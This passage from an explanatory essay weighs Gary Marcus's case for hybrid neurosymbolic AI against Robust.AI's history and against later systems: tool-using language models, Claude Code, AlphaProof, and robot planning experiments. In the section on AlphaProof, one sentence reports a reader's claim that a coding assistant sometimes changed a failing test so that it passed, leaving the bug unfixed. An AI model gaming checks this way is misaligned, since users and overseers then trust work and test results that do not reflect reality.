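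Elsewhere in the interview, while complaining about another rival, LeCun listed the steps between having an idea and making it useful: getting it to work on a toy problem, getting it to work on a real one, explaining why it works, and deploying it. Robust.AI was Marcus's chance to take a hybrid approach to common sense through most of those steps. But LeCun's own proposal was also at an early stage. He compared it to knowing that the field needs a rocket without being able to say in detail how to build one.

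The two men also agreed about much of the problem. LeCun said that machines had less common sense than a cat and that making networks bigger would not be enough. He wanted systems to learn how the world works mainly by observation, without explicit symbols. He thought fully self-driving cars might be possible without common sense, though "you're going to have to engineer the hell out of it", and he expected such systems to be a temporary solution. Carter, a carefully engineered robot with a narrow job, is a modest example of such a system.

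### Has Marcus built anything?

A related complaint is that Marcus has promoted hybrids for decades without producing a successful one. A blogger wrote in the personal blog post *On Gary Marcus* that "he hasn't gone out and built anything he's been discussing". On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called trott defended Marcus as an advocate of combining neural networks with symbols. Another, ilaksh, replied that it would be different "if he had something to show for it", such as a hybrid that beat language models on their own benchmarks. These are individual opinions and don't show how many people share them. Both critics like the idea of hybrids, which the blogger considers the best interim approach and ilaksh thinks could bring huge gains.

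Neither of them mentions Robust.AI, and neither does LeCun in his remark. The company complicates their case because Marcus did try to build something. He helped found it, raised money for an explicitly hybrid engine and co-invented a cleaning robot. He had also sold Geometric.AI, then called Geometric Intelligence, to Uber in December 2016. Crowe notes that its use of Bayesian and "evolutionary" methods as well as deep learning had attracted Uber, and that Marcus ran Uber's AI lab for three months before stepping down.

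But critics could fairly use the same history to argue that Marcus has tried to build what he recommends and has no working example to show. A buyer can see value in a company, and someone can patent an invention, without anyone having built a machine with general common sense. Robust.AI has never presented such a machine in public.

It is unclear how much that counts against hybrids. Marcus recalls in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* that most researchers abandoned neural networks between about 2000 and 2010, shortly before the deep learning boom. Anyone who had taken that decade as proof that the approach was hopeless would have been badly wrong. But plenty of abandoned ideas stay abandoned, so the precedent is only a reason for patience.

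### What supporters can say

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of Robust.AI's course, but one could be pieced together from remarks that Marcus and others made about start-ups, research and money.

The simplest defence is that a start-up must find customers. Robotics and Automation News' *Robust AI raises $22.5 million to build ‘world’s first’ industrial-grade cognitive engine* quotes the October 2020 funding announcement, which already stressed "finding market fit". The need for customers explains why a company might sell carts while its founders still believed in the engine, but it does less to explain why the engine found no market. Customers may not have wanted it, or there may have been nothing ready for them to buy. These explanations have very different implications for Marcus's view, and the company has not said which is right.

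A second defence is that a small firm cannot settle a research question. Marcus told Carnegie Council that building AI able to understand the medical literature was something "no start-up can do", because it was too big. The work would need neurosymbolic methods and a large knowledge base that nobody wants to make alone. He proposed an international institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He had first suggested this in 2017, two years before Robust.AI was founded, so he didn't invent the idea to excuse the company.

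If he was right about the scale of the problem, Robust.AI's failure to deliver a general engine is weak evidence against hybrids, but it does count against the company's original plan, which relied on a small team and a short timetable. A small firm can still contribute evidence without settling the question. For example, testing a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen with and without explicit knowledge would have been informative even if nobody bought the robot.

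Marcus has also criticized how AI research is funded. He told Solar Daily that when the industry goes "all-in on LLMs", any better alternative "gets starved out". In the interview *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022), he accused well-funded deep learning researchers of trying to "crowd other people out". By February 2025, he estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been invested in pure scaling, the bet that bigger models and more data would be enough. That is about 22,000 times the $22.5 million that Robust.AI had raised by October 2020.

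The comparison exaggerates the funding gap because it sets an entire industry against one young company. Robust.AI is also a weak example of a hybrid that nobody would fund, since Barrett backed it partly for its symbolic ideas. Other such projects, including Cyc and AlphaGo, have been well funded. Marcus's complaint is more convincing as a claim that long-term, general research on hybrids lacks money than as a claim that hybrids have never had a chance.

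### Different accounts of the founding

Coverage of Robust.AI from 2019 and from 2026 gives different impressions of what the company was for. In Crowe's account, Marcus was writing his book on the limits of deep learning when he realized that robots were a good platform for attacking the hard problems of cognitive science. He settled on a robotics business and immediately turned to Brooks. In Winn's article for MIT News, the story begins when Brooks runs into Jules at a robotics conference and says he is thinking of starting a software company.

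| Account | Founder or founders in the foreground | Purpose of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Crowe, June 2019 | Marcus and Brooks | Common-sense reasoning for robots |
| MIT Technology Review, August 2019 | Brooks | Software for a range of robots |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2021 | Brooks | Teaching robots common sense |
| Winn, November 2026 | Jules and Brooks | Software likened to a video game engine |

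The two stories can both be true, since Marcus may have recruited Brooks, who then recruited Jules. Even before Marcus left, the August 2019 profile of Brooks described the start-up without mentioning Marcus or common sense, so his departure does not fully explain his absence from the story. A profile of one founder naturally focuses on that founder, which may also explain why Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, another profile of Brooks, introduces Jules as Brooks's co-founder.

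MIT News probably chose founders Brooks and Jules because they still work at the company and could talk about what it sells now. Its interest in MIT people alone can't explain the choice, because Marcus also did his doctoral research at MIT.

Comparing Robust.AI's platform to a video game engine affects how the company's later switch to carts looks. Studios license a game engine so that they don't each have to write the same basic software, and Robust.AI hoped robot makers would license its platform for the same reason. The comparison describes that business plan but omits the claim that robots need explicit knowledge and reasoning. If the company set out only to make shared software for robots, its Carter cart looks like an ordinary narrowing of the product, but if it set out to give robots common sense, it gave up most of its original aim.

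The 2019 reports are better evidence of what the company promised, because they quote Marcus and Christensen describing the plan at the time. Brooks's private hopes for the product are less certain, and he may well have wanted something closer to a game engine from the start.

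## Evidence from other AI systems and robots

Robust.AI has never published a test of a hybrid robot against a purely learned one, so the most direct evidence about Marcus's idea comes from systems that other people built. Much of the dispute over that evidence turns on the word "hybrid", which people use in at least three senses:

- Mixed software contains both neural networks and conventional code. Carter belongs here, and so does nearly every commercial AI product.
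- A tool-using model is a neural network that calls a symbolic program, such as a calculator or a proof checker, when it needs one.
- A knowledge-centred system stores explicit facts about the world, reasons over them and maintains a cognitive model of its situation. Marcus called for this in 2020, and the cognitive engine was supposed to be one.

Success with mixed software or tool use shows that symbols are useful, but not that a robot needs explicit common sense.

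### Language models that run code

In July 2025 Marcus argued, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that two new language models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had proved him right without their makers admitting it. Both models could write a Python program, run it and use the result, and they did better with this ability than without it.

Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers below 10,000 contain exactly one 7. A model with this ability can write a few lines of code that test every number, and the Python interpreter, which executes the code, will return 2,916. Like the conventional program in Marcus's copying example, the code works just as well on numbers that appeared in no training data. But the interpreter cannot check whether the code matches the request. If the model misreads the request and writes code that counts numbers with at least one 7, the interpreter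 will return 3,439 just as reliably.

Marcus's favourite figures came from Humanity's Last Exam, which Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* describes as 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. He called xAI's chart of the results "one of the most vindicating things I have ever seen". *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives scores for three models:

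| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 points |
| o3 | 21% | 24.9% | 3.9 points |

Tools helped all three, though o3, the other model in Marcus's title, gained less than a third as much as Grok 4. The larger problem is that not all the tools were symbolic: according to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), they were Python and the internet. Looking up a line of Latin online is not reasoning with symbols, and the published scores don't show how much each tool helped.

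Marcus also cites results on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. These results are cleaner evidence because the models didn't look anything up. Apple researchers found that language models working without code broke down on versions with eight discs, and another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 write a program. Code also appears to help models with mathematics. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 scored 98.4% on a 2025 competition paper with Python, but warned against comparing this with scores from models without it, since a computer makes the paper much easier.

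Marcus wrote that the companies were building this capacity in "rather than learning it", which is only half right. Engineers supplied the interpreter, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o3 to use tools and to judge when they would help. xAI did the same with Grok 4, in a training run that used over ten times as much computing power as its predecessors. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2018 that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". The makers of the 2025 models did both, putting a program inside and then using a great deal of training to teach the network what to do with it.

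### Is a Python interpreter enough?

A language model with an interpreter doesn't look much like the machine Marcus described in 2020. It has no store of axioms about containers, and it keeps no explicit count of the frogs on the log unless it writes one into a program. One commenter in a Hacker News thread that NotInOurNames started treated the arrangement as unremarkable. The commenter argued that everyone knows many logic problems need search, so it makes sense for a language model to write out the problem and let a dedicated program solve it.

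Marcus's answer is partly about the definition of "neurosymbolic". He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote that combining a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic and that everyone uses the term this way. But Belle and Marcus (2026) say in a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that it is a "nuanced point of debate" whether a Python interpreter counts in just the same way as a SAT solver. A SAT solver works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, whereas an interpreter runs whatever code it receives.

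*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, applies a stricter test, counting tool use only if the model produces something with an exact meaning, such as a program, query or proof, which a symbolic system then executes or checks. o3's Python programs pass this test, but a plain web search does not. The test seems sensible, and it makes the Hanoi results better evidence for Marcus than the exam scores.

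Marcus also conceded in the July 2025 essay that AI needs much closer integration than a "mere bolt-on", that explicit cognitive models remain "very much underexplored", and that o3 made up facts more often than its predecessor, o1. In a 2025 interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he said that combining neural networks with classical AI would not be enough to produce a system that could observe something and build a structured account of how it works. At a 2026 software conference, according to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said better world models and reasoning about time and space were at least a decade away.

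Belle and Marcus similarly call hybrids "likely necessary" but not sufficient. They say that models with tools often lack the common sense to turn a word problem into the right calculation, and that they don't reliably understand how to use the tools. The first problem is a larger-scale version of the mistake about the number of 7s, and it is the bottleneck Marcus had suspected in 2020.

Grok 4 and o3 are good evidence for tool use but weak evidence for putting explicit knowledge at the core, because neither model has it there. Marcus still deserves credit for insisting on symbols when Hinton was dismissing them.

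### Claude Code

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus made the bolder claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was better "because it is neurosymbolic", and not because of scaling. He based this on a leak of the program's source code. He wrote that the program had at its centre a 3,167-line "kernel" that consisted largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting.

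Many commenters on Marcus's post were unconvinced. One pointed out that if ordinary control code makes a system neurosymbolic, so does the code that checks ChatGPT users' passwords. Another noted that many other coding programs wrap a language model in similar software. Marcus himself called the symbolic part "a mess".

The number of branches is weak evidence of how much they contribute. If the rules were the main reason for Claude Code's success, an older language model with the same rules should do nearly as well, and the newest model should do badly without them. Marcus cites no test of either prediction. By the standard he applies here, Carter's hand-written rules for people and pallets would also vindicate his case for hybrid AI.

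But Claude Code does more than surround a model with rules. As a coding agent, it can write a change, run conventional programs that look for errors, and use their reports to try again. It is therefore a tool-using model as well as a combination of a model and conventional code, and it is reasonable to think the checking helps. Replying to readers, Marcus called Claude Code an important step with many more to go. His post describes neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point of his four-part programme from 2020, with the other three parts still to come.

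### A neural generator and a symbolic checker

The division of labour is clearer in mathematics. Belle and Marcus discuss AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that helped reach silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024. Its language model guides a search for proofs written in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the rules.

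For example, such a system could prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). Lean would accept that step, but if the network proposed 2*mn* instead, Lean would reject it and the search would have to try something else. The network can therefore make many mistakes without any reaching the finished proof. The system uses the network to generate ideas, which are hard to write rules for, and relies on Lean for the reliability that Marcus finds missing in neural networks.

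This is stronger support for hybrids than the exam scores, because the symbolic part determines what counts as an answer. But Lean can't check whether someone has stated the right theorem. Programmers have a similar problem with tests. One reader of Marcus's post said that a coding assistant, when asked to look into a failing test, sometimes changed the test instead of fixing the bug.

Robots have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for most of what they need to know. Software can check that a route doesn't pass through a wall on the map, but it can't use a set of rules to confirm when a driver will come back for a pallet. Belle and Marcus suggest that ideas from Cyc could help make language models trustworthy, but their most impressive results come from mathematics, where the rules are complete and exact.

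### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its inputs were an image from a fixed camera, another from a camera on the robot's wrist, the gripper's position, and a sentence such as "Pick the blue block".

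The network outputs a short series of movements, each described by seven numbers: three for how far to move the gripper, three for how far to turn it, and one to open or close it. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the network produces the next series. The network learns by imitation, adjusting its connections until its movements match those in recorded demonstrations. Nobody has to program in what a block is, and the network doesn't have to keep a list of the blocks on the table.

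A vision-language-action (VLA) model learns to see, interpret and act in a single network, which is nearly the opposite of the separate reasoning layer that Robust.AI planned in 2019.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

Duggan and colleagues, at Tufts University, compared π0 with a hybrid in a simulation of the Tower of Hanoi, using coloured blocks instead of discs. They trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks. The hybrid was trained on only 50 demonstrations, each of a single stacking move. It used these, and labels that people had given to the steps, to derive symbolic rules for when a move is possible and what it changes. A conventional planner used the rules to find a sequence of moves, and small neural networks carried them out.

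The researchers also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

| Task | π0 alone | π0 with correct plans | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The hybrid's training also took 34 minutes instead of more than a day and a half, and used about an eightieth of the energy.

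It is tempting to conclude that π0 couldn't plan. But three blocks take seven moves, and a robot that succeeds at 87% of single moves would complete all seven only about 38% of the time:

0.87⁷ ≈ 0.38

That is close to π0's actual 34%. For the hybrid, the same calculation gives 0.99⁷, or about 93%, compared with an actual 95%. The calculation is rough because it assumes that each move succeeds or fails independently, and π0's failures were concentrated early in the game. Still, clumsy movements could account for most of the gap on three blocks, and Duggan and colleagues also mainly blame low-level errors such as missed grasps.

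The version with correct plans is stronger evidence for this. If planning had been the main weakness, correct plans should have helped, but this version didn't finish a single game. The researchers suspect the wider variety of commands in its training made its movements less precise. They also kept a default setting in π0's training software that didn't suit their data, although they say changing it didn't alter the overall pattern.

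With four blocks, the puzzle takes 15 moves. At a success rate of 87% per move, π0 should have finished about six of the 50 games, but it finished none. Both versions appeared to repeat the three-block solution and carried the first block to the right-hand platform instead of the middle one, even when the instruction named the middle. This is much like the failure in Marcus's copying test.

The hybrid's success therefore supports explicit structure, though planning was probably not the only cause. The system also had software that located each block and measured its position relative to the gripper, which probably helped it move more accurately. It was a knowledge-centred system on a very small scale, with rules, reasoning and a record of where things were, but all of its knowledge was about stacking blocks. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed the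 result but pointed out that the system was "purpose-built" and said he wants a general one that can work out what each situation requires.

Another test in the same study complicates the case for symbolic planners. The researchers asked three neural models to plan from pictures of the starting position and the goal. Two small models produced no valid plans, but GPT-5, a general language model from 2025, produced the best possible plan 84% of the time. It had no special training on these blocks, although the prompt explained the rules. The other 16% of its plans were invalid, which is too many for a factory, but its success rate was far higher than one would expect if neural networks couldn't plan.

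### Adding plans to learned control

Other researchers have kept the VLA and given it some explicit help. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks an instruction into a list of basic steps and uses a pointer to track which step the robot has reached, so the VLA has to deal only with the current step. On a physical robot, the success rate rose from 40% to 60%.

In simulation, Zhu and colleagues' system scored 76.5% on a standard set of tasks called LIBERO, against 71.2% for the underlying VLA. On LIBERO-Plus, altered versions of those tasks that were not in the training data, it scored 51.8% against 45.4%. Both scores were higher with the explicit plan, but the system still lost 24.7 points when conditions changed, almost as much as the 25.8 points the plain VLA lost. Unfamiliar conditions were Marcus's main concern in *Rebooting AI*, and the plan did little to help with them here. Zhu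 and colleagues also added a new round of training on successful attempts, so the plan may not account for all of the improvement.

*SkipVLA* (2026) describes a more practical combination, in which classical planning takes over some of the robot's steps so that the VLA runs less often. In 20 trials on each of three pick-and-place tasks with physical robots, this improved success and speed with both VLAs tested. In successful trials, it also cut energy use by 29.1% with one VLA and 52.4% with the other. The design resembles Carter's combination of neural perception and conventional route planning, and the results are good evidence for mixed software, but the trials didn't test common sense.

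Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, come closer to a cognitive model. They find that VLAs can perform short skills but become unreliable in long procedures, where a robot must remember what it has done and choose what to do next. Their system adds a graph of how actions depend on each other, and a memory that records the current step, the completed steps and relevant images. They apply it to clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. A robot with such a record doesn't have to infer from one camera image whether it has already passed the surgeon a clamp. But the record covers a known procedure and would not help much with an event that nobody had put in the graph.

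### Where the everyday knowledge comes from

Of the tasks in this section, household tasks are the closest to what the cognitive engine was meant to do. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a system in two simulated home environments, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. A neural model that handles images and language first gathers the necessary information about the scene, and then a symbolic search works out a sequence of actions. The system succeeded on 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld, depending on the size of the neural model. A small model with the search was more reliable than a much larger model without it.

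That is impressive support for explicit planning, but it comes from a simulator, which has a fixed list of actions with definite effects that a search can rely on. In a real kitchen, opening a cupboard may also knock over the mug behind the door.

The division of labour also differs from the one Marcus proposed in 2020, in which everyday knowledge was to be explicit. Here a trained neural model interprets the scene, and the symbols mainly track the situation and put actions in order. Some of the knowledge that Christensen's couch-or-bed example called for can now come from training on images and text instead of hand-written rules about living rooms.

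Stacking blocks and moving objects across a table require little knowledge of people or of unusual causes, so these robot results don't show whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) have acquired common sense. A better test would use VLAs to control robots in homes that weren't in their training data and include unusual situations, such as a resident who sleeps in the living room.

Some prominent researchers expect the explicit facts to be a dead end. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who thinks adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The Tufts hybrid partly addresses both objections. It derived its rules from demonstrations, so nobody had to write them by hand, and it learned them separately from its movements, so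 the two kinds of learning didn't have to be compatible. But people still had to label the steps, which is easy for 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks but would be an enormous job for everything that happens in a home.
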